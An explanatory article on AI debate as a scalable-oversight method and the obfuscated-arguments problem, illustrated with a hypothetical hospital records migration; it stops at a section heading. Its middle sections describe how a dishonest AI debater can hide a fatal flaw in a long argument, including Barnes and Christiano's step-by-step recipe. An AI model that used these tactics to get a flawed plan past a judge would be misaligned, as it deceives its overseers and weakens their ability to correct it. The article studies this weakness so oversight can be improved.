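# Flaws too diffuse to point at in long multi-step AI plans

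## How rival AI systems are meant to expose a bad plan

A diffuse flaw makes a plan fail even though nobody can show a judge a single faulty step. Such flaws are a problem for scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In one method, called debate, one AI system proposes and defends a plan, and a rival system criticises it. A judge, who is either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, decides whether to accept the plan but has the time or skill to check only a few steps. The rival is meant to search the plan and show the judge what is wrong with it. This doesn't work for a diffuse flaw, because the rival can have good reason to expect the plan to fail and still have no faulty step to show.

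Long plans matter more as AI systems take on longer work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October 2026 the company's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge's instructions can be as simple as to reward whichever side said the most useful true thing.

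Debate in this form is a training method. The judge's verdicts supply the reward, and after training the system can answer without an opponent. The rival therefore serves to shape what the proposer learns to propose. Whether this works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. Where the claim holds, they hope that both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

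"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither side lists the considerations for and against each place. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

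A debate can be short because it follows a single path through the tree of points and counterpoints that bear on a question. The whole tree is usually far too large to show anyone. Irving and colleagues argue that one path, which would normally be poor evidence about the whole tree, becomes good evidence when two strong opponents have picked it, just as an amateur can learn which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game and counting the score.

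Irving and colleagues had actions in mind as well as questions from the start. They refer in their abstract to a "question or proposed action", and for a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, they prescribe one debate per action, since the system can work out each action only after taking the previous one. A plan that the proposer presents whole, before anything has happened, seems closer to another case in their paper, an answer too big to show the judge. Their example is a hundred-page report, of which the debaters reveal small parts as needed. Treating a long plan as an answer of that kind is a small extension of their proposal, and seems a natural one.

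Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players while at OpenAI, described a debate over a plan in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. One copy of a model suggests a plan and says it will have good consequences. A second copy objects that the plan would also give the model a lot of power, which the judge would not want. If the second copy can back up the objection, the judge rejects the plan and the model learns from that. Otherwise, the judge accepts the plan if it looks good in other respects.

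Accepting a plan because a critic failed to substantiate an objection makes sense only if the critic would have succeeded against a bad plan. Barnes herself made nearly the same point when she wrote that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opposing side is really raising the relevant criticisms.

In an experiment in the 2018 paper, strong critics helped a weak judge, a small image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it classified 59.4% of digits correctly. Irving and colleagues then had two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had committed to in advance, and accuracy rose to 88.9%. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so they could test thousands of continuations before each move. The result is encouraging for cases where opponents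 play close to their best, but it is weak evidence about long plans because the whole game lasted six moves.

### Narrowing the dispute

For anything long, the debaters need a way to get from a large claim to a small one, which recursive debate provides.

1. The proposer makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims which, taken together, would establish it.
2. The rival picks one of the smaller claims and disputes it.
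3. The proposer splits the disputed claim in the same way, and the rival picks again.
4. When the disputed claim is small enough, the judge checks it and decides the debate on that point alone.

The repeated splitting is called decomposition. It works because, if the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one, a false larger claim must have at least one false part. A rival that picks a false part every time will end at a small claim that the judge will see is false. If an honest proposer has a correct argument, every part is true, so the rival ends at a true claim whichever parts it picks. The judge must confirm in each round that the parts together guarantee the larger claim, then check one small claim at the end.

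Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. Suppose one AI system writes a large pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before joining the main code, and a second AI system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step on that input. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The human judge then settles the debate by looking up which version is installed.

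The judge here settled a dispute about a large body of code without reading it. The dispute began when the reviewer named a function and an input on which it fails, and every later move only defended that claim. A reviewer who strongly suspected that the pull request was broken somewhere, but could not name a function, could not have started. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark that finding bugs directly by reading code is hard, and that a reviewer can often estimate where bugs are likely without being able to identify one.

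The same method can be applied to an argument that is one long chain with no obvious branches. According to Irving and colleagues, the proposer can state where the first half of the chain ends up, and the debaters can then choose which half to discuss. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debate narrows to a single inference, simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what the terms mean. They expect readers to find this uncomfortable, and ask whether one side might slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other side fails to point out.

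### How far a debate can reach

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Without debaters, this judge can decide only what it can compute itself. With one system offering answers for it to check, it can decide problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Each further round of reply and counter-reply between two debaters extends the range of problems it can decide. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the input, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

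PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This very large class includes perfect play in any board game of polynomial length, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of the process at any one moment stays small.

Counting prime numbers shows how little work the judge has to do. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number *x*, and also how many there are below *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob chooses again, and they continue until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If *x* is 200 bits long, this takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and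 run one primality test.

To say which half contains the false count, Bob has to know the true count or have some other way of telling that Alice's is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) operations for *n*-bit numbers, or about 2^100 for 200-bit numbers, which is far beyond any computer. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the prover-estimator paper, call the assumption of unlimited power too strong, and later protocols work with debaters of limited power.

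*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) sharpens the contrast between the judge's work and the rival's by showing how little the judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the transcript, to reach the right verdict. It proves that a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide (the class PSPACE/poly, or PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length). The judge cannot do much better, because any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input needs at least log *n*. For an input of a million bits, the paper's estimate is around 20 queries.

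The result relies on a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of *s* logic gates that carries out the computation. Bob either accepts them all or names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer to that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then reads three bits of Alice's record to check whether the gate's output matches its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total. The figure of 20 queries is somewhat optimistic for harder problems, since the judge's own procedure may correspond to a circuit much larger than the input. Even with a trillion gates, though, the judge would read only about 43 bits.

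The theorem leaves out how much work Bob must do. For a plain circuit, he can recheck the gates one at a time until he finds the bad one, which is straightforward but slow if the circuit is big. For the hardest problems in the class, the honest side must first play a perfect game of debate. The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. So the bottleneck is probably finding the flaw, not the judge's reading time. A rival that knows where the flaw is can give the judge its location in a few dozen bits, but a judge who reads more of the transcript does not make the flaw easier for the rival to find.

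### A plan in 64 steps

Suppose an AI system proposes a 64-step plan to move a hospital's patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The plan is conjunctive, meaning that the whole move fails if any step fails.

The proposer's top claim is that after step 64 every record will be in the new system, complete and correct, with the wards using it. It splits this into two claims. Steps 1 to 32 will produce a tested copy of the records and a trained staff. Steps 33 to 64, starting from there, will transfer the live records and retire the old system. Suppose the rival has found a mistake in step 41, which loads the table of patients' medicines. It disputes the second half. The proposer splits that half, and the rival disputes steps 33 to 48, then in later rounds steps 41 to 48, 41 to 44, 41 to 42, and finally step 41 alone. After six halvings, the rival points out that the conversion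 file for this step reads doses in micrograms as if they were milligrams. The judge checks one line of the file.

The full tree of claims about this plan has 127 entries, counting the top claim, the 64 single steps and the claims in between. The judge has heard 13 of them and checked one step. The rival chose between two halves six times, which gives six bits of information, exactly enough to name one step out of 64. It could just as well have pointed to step 41 at the outset, as Bob points to a gate.

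The halving has the same form as a decomposition in the prover-estimator paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the record of a computation into two parts that must both be correct, and keep splitting until single steps remain. Applying this method to a hospital plan is an inference, and the fit is looser. A fixed rule determines whether a logic gate is right, but many steps of a real plan are forecasts about what staff, suppliers and machines will do, and a judge can often say only that such a step looks reasonable.

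The example also went smoothly because the rival had identified step 41 before the debate began. Suppose instead that it had evidence only that migrations of this kind often go wrong and that several things about this one look worse than usual. It would still have to pick a half in every round. One wrong choice would leave only sound steps, so the judge would end up checking one of them and, by the rule that Barnes described, accept the plan. Debate experiments had produced arguments with this property by 2020, and researchers named the difficulty the obfuscated-arguments problem.

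## How a plan can be wrong with no step anyone can name

The first arguments of this kind came from an OpenAI project in which people played all the parts, including the debaters and judges. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the project's first stage, in the second half of 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports the later results. By then the team had fixed most of the ways a dishonest debater could fool a judge, but there was one it could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

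### Physics questions and human debaters

Each debate had two debaters who knew a good deal of physics and a judge who knew little. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the transcript. They set the bar that high because they were looking for a systematic advantage for honesty rather than a small statistical edge.

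Good judges were hard to find. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tried to finish as fast as possible. The team then tried very smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably. Judges later recruited through Positly, a similar service, also made poor judgements, partly because of inattention and weak reasoning. The team therefore gave candidates a short test. To pass, they had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the much harder debate questions would be beyond them.

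### Tricks that new rules could stop

In the earliest debates the two sides exchanged free text, and the dishonest debater could often get away with being evasive. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. The team replaced free text with a form of recursive debate, in which each side made an argument of two to four short claims per round and objected to parts of the other's argument.

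Short claims caused another problem, because a 250-character claim can be ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but that doesn't imply that the tub overflows. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make the tub overflow, but that displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning helped defend the claim being challenged.

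The original form of cross-examination addressed this problem. A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning, and if they vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. A debater surprised by an answer could go back to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds could answer the question.

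A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. The honest debater had to attack a single claim, so it had nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano describe the remedy, which was to add a question to every round about which answer that round's claims better support. The honest debater could choose to dispute that question.

Some dishonest debaters could stall by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same point. Under the revised rules, a debater gave up a small part of its score each time it chose where the debate went next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake earns back more than the debater gave up. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

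The team made two more changes to how the debate handled doubt. If the judge just rewards the better answer, a debater who calls a claim 99.99% likely beats one who calls it 98% likely in 98 cases out of 100, even when 98% is the right figure. So the team scored probabilities with a rule under which a debater does best on average by stating its real belief. It also let debaters make the probability of one claim depend on whether another is true. An honest debater may know that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. It could now give the first a 50% chance, and the second no chance if the first is true. This states the doubt accurately but doesn't identify the false claim.

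Payments and cross-examination both work best for a debater who knows where the other side made a mistake. A debater who doesn't know has no reason to choose one branch over another and can't expect to earn back what it pays.

### The trick that remained

The team had already met this difficulty in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise you could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued from Bernoulli's principle that a fluid's pressure is lower where the fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had a higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, even though she had made the argument herself.

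Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to settle one very small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments against each other in a subject they don't understand. For the same reason, a judge might not favor the perpetual-motion argument even though it is simpler.

Barnes and Christiano later set out the conditions for what they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater acts as proposer here and the honest one as rival. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, and:

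- a small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid;
- the argument is so large that working through it in any naive way is unlikely to turn up a flaw;
- neither side knows where the flaws are, so the most the rival can say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They also require that the honest side be unable to convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw in its argument if there had been one. Otherwise, the judge would give the honest argument, in which nobody has found a flaw, more weight than the obfuscated one. The honest side may fail to convince the judge because it learned to recognize sound arguments from many examples and cannot convey that intuition in a debate.

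Later papers often use a narrower version of the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case where just one sub-claim is false and a rival can only guess which one.

The proposer can meet these conditions without knowing where the flaw is, and is probably better off not knowing. In the form of debate that Barnes described to Filan, the debaters are two copies of the same model and share their internal activations, so a proposer that planted a mistake on purpose would risk revealing its location to the rival. The proposer also need not intend to hide anything, since a system that earns reward whenever nobody refutes it could plausibly learn to argue this way by trial and error.

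*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. That fits a debate in which both sides defend an answer. Barnes considered draws about as bad as losses, since a method that always ends in a draw is unusable. With a plan, only the proposer has something to defend, so the judge is more likely to accept the plan than to call a draw.

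### A number with a hidden factor

Prime numbers give the simplest example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that such a number has factors. The Miller–Rabin test does some arithmetic with the number and a smaller number picked at random. A prime passes for every choice of smaller number, whereas an odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of them. One failure proves that factors exist without revealing any of them. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the RSA encryption system depends on that.

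Suppose the proposer claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the proposer divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. The rival has run a primality test, which shows that at least one of these claims is false. The rival must pick an interval, which the proposer divides again, and so on down to a single number that the judge can check by division.

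The smaller factor of RSA-2048 lies below 2^1024, so if the proposer halves the range each time, the debate takes about 1,024 rounds. Picking the right half every time would factor the number, so no rival of realistic power can do it. A rival that guesses will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will find the proposer's last claim true. The proposer doesn't know where the factors are either. In the 2020 version it claims only that there is no factor below some number X and none above it, and it chooses X so that both claims seem about equally likely to be false.

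Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice. The rival can reply with the test and a proof that it works. A judge may well see that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, and could refuse any argument whose mistakes would be as hard to find as those factors.

### Four claims, one of them false

Formal logic has a construction that works for any false claim. The notation A ⇒ F means "A implies F", which is false only when A is true and F is false.

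The proposer has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true and claims both A and A ⇒ F, which together would establish F. It then supports A in the same way using another such statement, B, and supports A ⇒ F using a third, C. The tree now has four claims at the bottom, called leaves.

| Leaf | False only if |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
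| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four cases on the right holds, so exactly one leaf is false, regardless of which of A, B and C are true. If the three statements are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, each leaf has a one in four chance of being false.

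The same step works at any depth. To split a claim X, the proposer picks a new statement P and claims P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X, which together imply X. If X is true, both are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, namely P ⇒ X if P is true and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X if P is false. The first split, into A and A ⇒ F, also leaves exactly one false claim, since A ⇒ F is false just when A is true. Each later level doubles the number of claims and keeps the number of false ones at one, so after *n* levels exactly one of the 2^*n* leaves is false.

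With ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and a judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time. To reach the false leaf, the rival has to work out whether each of ten statements is true, one after another, starting with A. If the proposer picks statements that neither side can settle, the rival can only guess. The example is artificial in that its leaves grow longer and more convoluted with depth, whereas a useful decomposition ends in claims simple enough for the judge to check.

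### The general recipe

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that does much the same in ordinary language.

1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim has enough substance to help the case even if it is false.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
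5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeat the procedure.

The 50% in the second step keeps the rival from knowing where to attack. If the answer is wrong, either the sub-claim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. The rival would attack the sub-claim if it had a 5% chance of being true, and the implication if that chance were 95%. At about 50%, the rival has no reason to prefer either. After many repetitions, the proposer is either defending something true or has collected many false statements that the rules allow it to assume, and with those it can easily defend a false answer.

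The hospital migration can serve as an example, although Barnes and Christiano did not apply the recipe to a plan like it. Suppose the plan will fail, and both AI systems expect this on general evidence alone. The proposer still has to defend the plan.

The first sub-claim is that the rehearsal in the first half of the plan will copy every type of record the hospital holds. This is almost certainly true if the plan is going to work. If the plan is going to fail, there is perhaps an even chance that the sub-claim is true, since the trouble may lie in the rehearsal or come afterwards. The second sub-claim is that the live transfer will succeed after such a rehearsal. The rival believes that one of the two is false but can't tell which.

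The proposer supports the first claim by saying that the old system's export includes records that clerks have merged or locked, and that such an export makes the rehearsal complete. It supports the second by saying that no ward will enter prescriptions in the old system on the night of the changeover, and that nothing will go missing if there are no late entries. A competent project manager might say any of these things.

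After six rounds of splitting, the case for the plan rests on 64 small claims. Suppose for simplicity that exactly one is false and the rival has no idea which. The rival must then give each claim a 98.4% chance of being true, so it expects any claim the judge checks to hold up, though it is still confident that the plan as a whole will fail.

### What the trees looked like

Barnes and Christiano drew their physics arguments as trees of sub-questions, each with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers at one level were supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without looking over every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained it. As far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every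 physics question they had studied.

These arguments can't be recognised by their length, because the honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees for the honest side, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In the tree for the problem "Three bergs", only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes, and at one node the honest debater would probably have lost for lack of a suitable quotation from Wikipedia.

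At the leaves, the two debaters barely disagreed. The largest gap the researchers noted was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask. Suppose one debater gives a claim 99.9%, the other gives it 96%, and the score is logarithmic, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The 99.9% answer then has the better expected score only if the judge puts the claim's probability above about 98.9%, and few laypeople could honestly claim that much confidence about buoyancy.

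A reader of *Debate update* noticed that the honest debater in the ball example gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt equally over all the parts. If one of 25 claims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 96% chance of being true. A dishonest critic can assign the same probabilities to the claims in a sound argument.

### Why an expert can know without knowing where

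A person can be sure that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say which step towards it is false. Barnes and Christiano explain this by the difference between how an expert reaches a conclusion and how a layperson could check it. An expert has concepts that shorten the reasoning, and trusts them because of long experience. Barnes and Christiano judge that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson can verify step by step.

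In the water-pipe debate, Barnes got the answer in one step from conservation of energy. But the opposing argument was about pressure and flow speeds, and she couldn't use conservation of energy to tell which statement about pressure was wrong. The proposer can choose the terms of its own argument, and it does best to choose terms in which the rival's shortcut doesn't help find the error.

The rival could tell the judge that the argument looks wrong for its type. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debate about mechanics, where she might find it fishy that somebody had avoided a simpler argument from energy. But her only evidence would be that she had solved many problems and energy usually worked better. A judge who has not seen those problems can't check that, and an opponent can claim the reverse. Barnes said she would have no idea which argument strategies are reasonable in quantum physics.

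An AI system that has learned from a huge amount of data is probably in this position often. It may have picked up a rule of thumb because the rule worked on thousands of examples, without keeping a record of them. To justify the rule in a debate, the system would have to claim that the rule worked on both halves of the data, and its opponent would have to know which half to dispute. Barnes called it completely unreasonable to expect debaters to remember this.

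In theory, cross-examination extends the range of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with debaters of realistic power, one can essentially trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, where a fast randomised checker can verify a proof of manageable length. If the debaters can write out the whole proof, a checker can simply read it, so debate loses most of the saving in work that made it attractive.

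### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that people had already worried that optimal play can be too hard for real debaters. The only new observation they claimed was that, in ordinary-language debates between people, a dishonest debater can often cause this problem in a way that seems hard to distinguish from honest play. They also found examples in free-text debates, but the tactic's importance was less clear there because the dishonest debater had so many other tricks available.

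There is little evidence for "frequently". Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. The team had come up with a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone with practice could probably get good at making them. When a reader asked under the 2020 post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically." Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a stronger claim, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and take that as a sign that debates may tend towards it in some settings. The physics trees make that plausible, but the people who judged the flaws hard to find had mostly built the trees themselves. The theoretical difficulty is better supported, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) still describes it as a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols.

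There appears to be no direct evidence about action plans, since no published study seems to have tested obfuscated arguments on them. Irving and colleagues meant debate to cover proposed actions, and Barnes and Christiano described their aim as getting a model that recommends a plan to report the consequences it predicts, but the 2019 and 2020 debates were about physics questions. Judges in recent debate experiments also tend to evaluate answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, the judge sees a problem and a proposed answer. A comparable test with plans would need many long plans whose outcomes the experimenters already knew, and those are much harder to find than physics problems with known answers.

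## Four ways a defect can be spread across a plan

In the narrow version of the obfuscated-arguments problem, one claim among many is false and nobody knows which. A plan can also fail because many small risks add up, or because two sound steps don't work together. It can even achieve its goal and still do harm, because dozens of reasonable choices all push in the same direction. A rival facing any of these defects may have good reason to object without being able to point to a faulty step. But what the rival knows, and what it could usefully tell the judge, are different in each case.

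The 64-step hospital migration could have any of these defects. Barnes and Christiano describe conditions under which a few hidden flaws make a very large argument fail, and these conditions give a rough test of whether the obfuscated-arguments problem strictly applies.

### One fatal step in an unknown place

Suppose exactly one of the 64 steps will fail, and it is equally likely to be any of them. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds it with probability 10/64, or about 16%. The judge needs 32 checks for an even chance of finding it, and 58 for a 90% chance.

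Ten clean checks are therefore weak evidence. If the judge initially put the chance that the plan contained a fatal step at 50%, ten clean checks would lower it only to about 46%. The rival can't add much, since no step looks more likely to be fatal than another.

This is the standard obfuscated-arguments problem, except that 64 steps is a small number. A rival that can reliably check one step can check all 64 before the debate starts and find the flaw. So the problem strictly arises only if the plan is far longer, or if the rival can't recognise the bad step even when examining it directly. Many forecasts meet the second condition. "The supplier will deliver the servers by March" may turn out to be false, but nobody can establish that in January.

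### Many small risks

Suppose that no step is bad, but each has a small chance of failing, independently of the others. If each step works with probability 99.5%, all 64 work with probability 0.995^64, or about 73%. At 98% per step, that falls to 0.98^64, or about 27%. A hospital with a good fallback might go ahead at 73%, but it would be reckless to do so at 27%.

At any single step, these plans differ by only 1.5 percentage points in their chance of success. Detecting that difference would take hundreds of trials, and nobody repeats a step of a one-off migration that many times. In 500 repetitions, a step with a 99.5% chance of success would fail about two or three times, and one with a 98% chance about ten times. A judge who looks at step 41 in either plan will probably conclude, correctly, that it should work.

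The rival may know a good deal about the plan as a whole, such as how often similar migrations have failed. It can show the judge that record and the multiplication, but it can't show a step that is clearly wrong. If the proposer gave every step a 99.5% chance of success and the true figure is 98%, then all 64 claims are false, each by an amount too small for the judge to see. Strictly, this isn't an obfuscated argument, because correcting a few steps would not rescue the plan, but that distinction doesn't help a judge who checks steps one at a time.

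Such a judge may reasonably accept every step and still reject the plan. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes each statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems rational. Makinson tentatively answered that the example shows only that each belief is rational, not that the whole set is. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some of his beliefs if he wants a rational set.

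A judge can avoid this consequence by keeping to probabilities, which Makinson's paper does not use. The judge can consistently give each of 64 independent steps a 98% chance of working and the whole plan a 27% chance. The problem arises when the judge turns the probabilities into a separate verdict on each step. If the judge accepts any step that is at least 95% likely to work, a plan of 64 accepted steps could have less than a 4% chance of success. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each step would need about a 99.84% chance.

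Makinson returned to the subject much later in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), which treats joining separately drawn conclusions as unreliable under uncertainty but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. "Lossy" fairly describes a long plan, where each join lowers confidence a little and 64 joins can remove most of it.

All these figures assume that the steps fail independently, and correlation can change them a great deal. Suppose each step still has a 2% risk, but 1.5 points of it come from the chance that the new database is unsuitable, which would make every step fail. The plan's chance of success is then about 71% instead of 27%. If the steps always failed together, it would be 98%. Failures that tend to exclude one another lower the chance of success instead. If each of the 64 steps has a 0.5% risk, the chance can't fall below 68%, because the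 risks add up to 32%. If each has a 2% risk, they add up to 128%, so the plan could be certain to fail.

A rival that multiplies as if the steps were independent may therefore overstate the danger. Multiplying is exact, even when the steps are correlated, if each figure is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones worked, so a judge should probably ask which kind of figure the rival is using. When the steps share a cause of failure, the rival can also point to it by asking the judge to check whether the database is suitable, and most of the defect is then no longer diffuse.

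### Steps that are sound alone and harmful together

Suppose step 12 of the migration turns off the old system's alerts for duplicate records, which would otherwise overwhelm the staff during copying. Step 50 then loads late records without a separate check for duplicates, relying on the old system to flag them. Each step is sensible on its own, but together they could leave a patient with two records, each listing half of the patient's medicines.

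A plan of 64 steps has 2,016 pairs of steps and 41,664 triples. A judge who checks all 64 steps one at a time compares no pairs, and one who compares ten of the steps with each other covers 45, or about 2% of the pairs.

Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls the result of this kind of defect a component interaction accident, in which every component meets its own requirements and the system still fails. Her example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that disappeared on arrival at Mars in December 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The onboard software's engineers had been told that this signal would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines too early. In Leveson's account, the legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not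 accounted for every way they could interact.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, and according to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the software accepted a touchdown if the signal lasted for only two consecutive readings. Tests showed the false signal occurred while the lander was still attached to its parachute.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, wrote the official *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). It calls the early shutdown only the probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent, though the investigators had little doubt about it. They also found that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". So this was an accident without a component failure only on Leveson's definition, under which a component that meets its specified requirements hasn't failed, even if it doesn't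 do what people wanted.

More troubling for debate, reviewers had thought of this failure before the landing. A team of more than 50 senior experts had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong, and JPL reports that it included a premature touchdown signal. After the contractor described how it had designed and tested the software, the team had no remaining concerns. In debate terms, the rival named the right combination and the judge accepted an assurance about one of its parts.

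A rival that has found a harmful combination of two steps can show it by putting them side by side. A rival that only suspects one has 2,016 possible pairs to consider in a 64-step plan, and halving the plan makes its position worse. The first split puts steps 1 to 32 in one claim and steps 33 to 64 in the other. This separates 1,024 of the pairs, so neither half contains them and the debate loses them whichever half it follows. If steps 12 and 50 are the problem, both halves may be sound, and the false claim is that two sound halves make a sound plan. Recursive debate requires the judge to confirm that claim, so the rival should attack it.

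So this defect is usually a gap in the proposer's argument. It becomes an obfuscated argument in the strict sense only if the proposer also makes explicit claims about the combinations and neither side can find the false one.

Planners can reduce the number of combinations that matter. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recommends decoupling, which means designing a system so that its parts have less effect on one another. Dulac and colleagues credit decoupling for the safety of air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and flights into phases, with carefully controlled handovers between them. The migration could likewise be divided into eight blocks of eight steps that affect each other only through checked handovers. Planners would then have 224 pairs of steps within the blocks and 28 pairs of blocks to examine, instead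 of 2,016 pairs of steps. Decoupling may make the plan slower or less capable, since people often choose tightly coupled designs for their efficiency and extra functions, as Dulac and colleagues point out.

### Defensible choices that all lean one way

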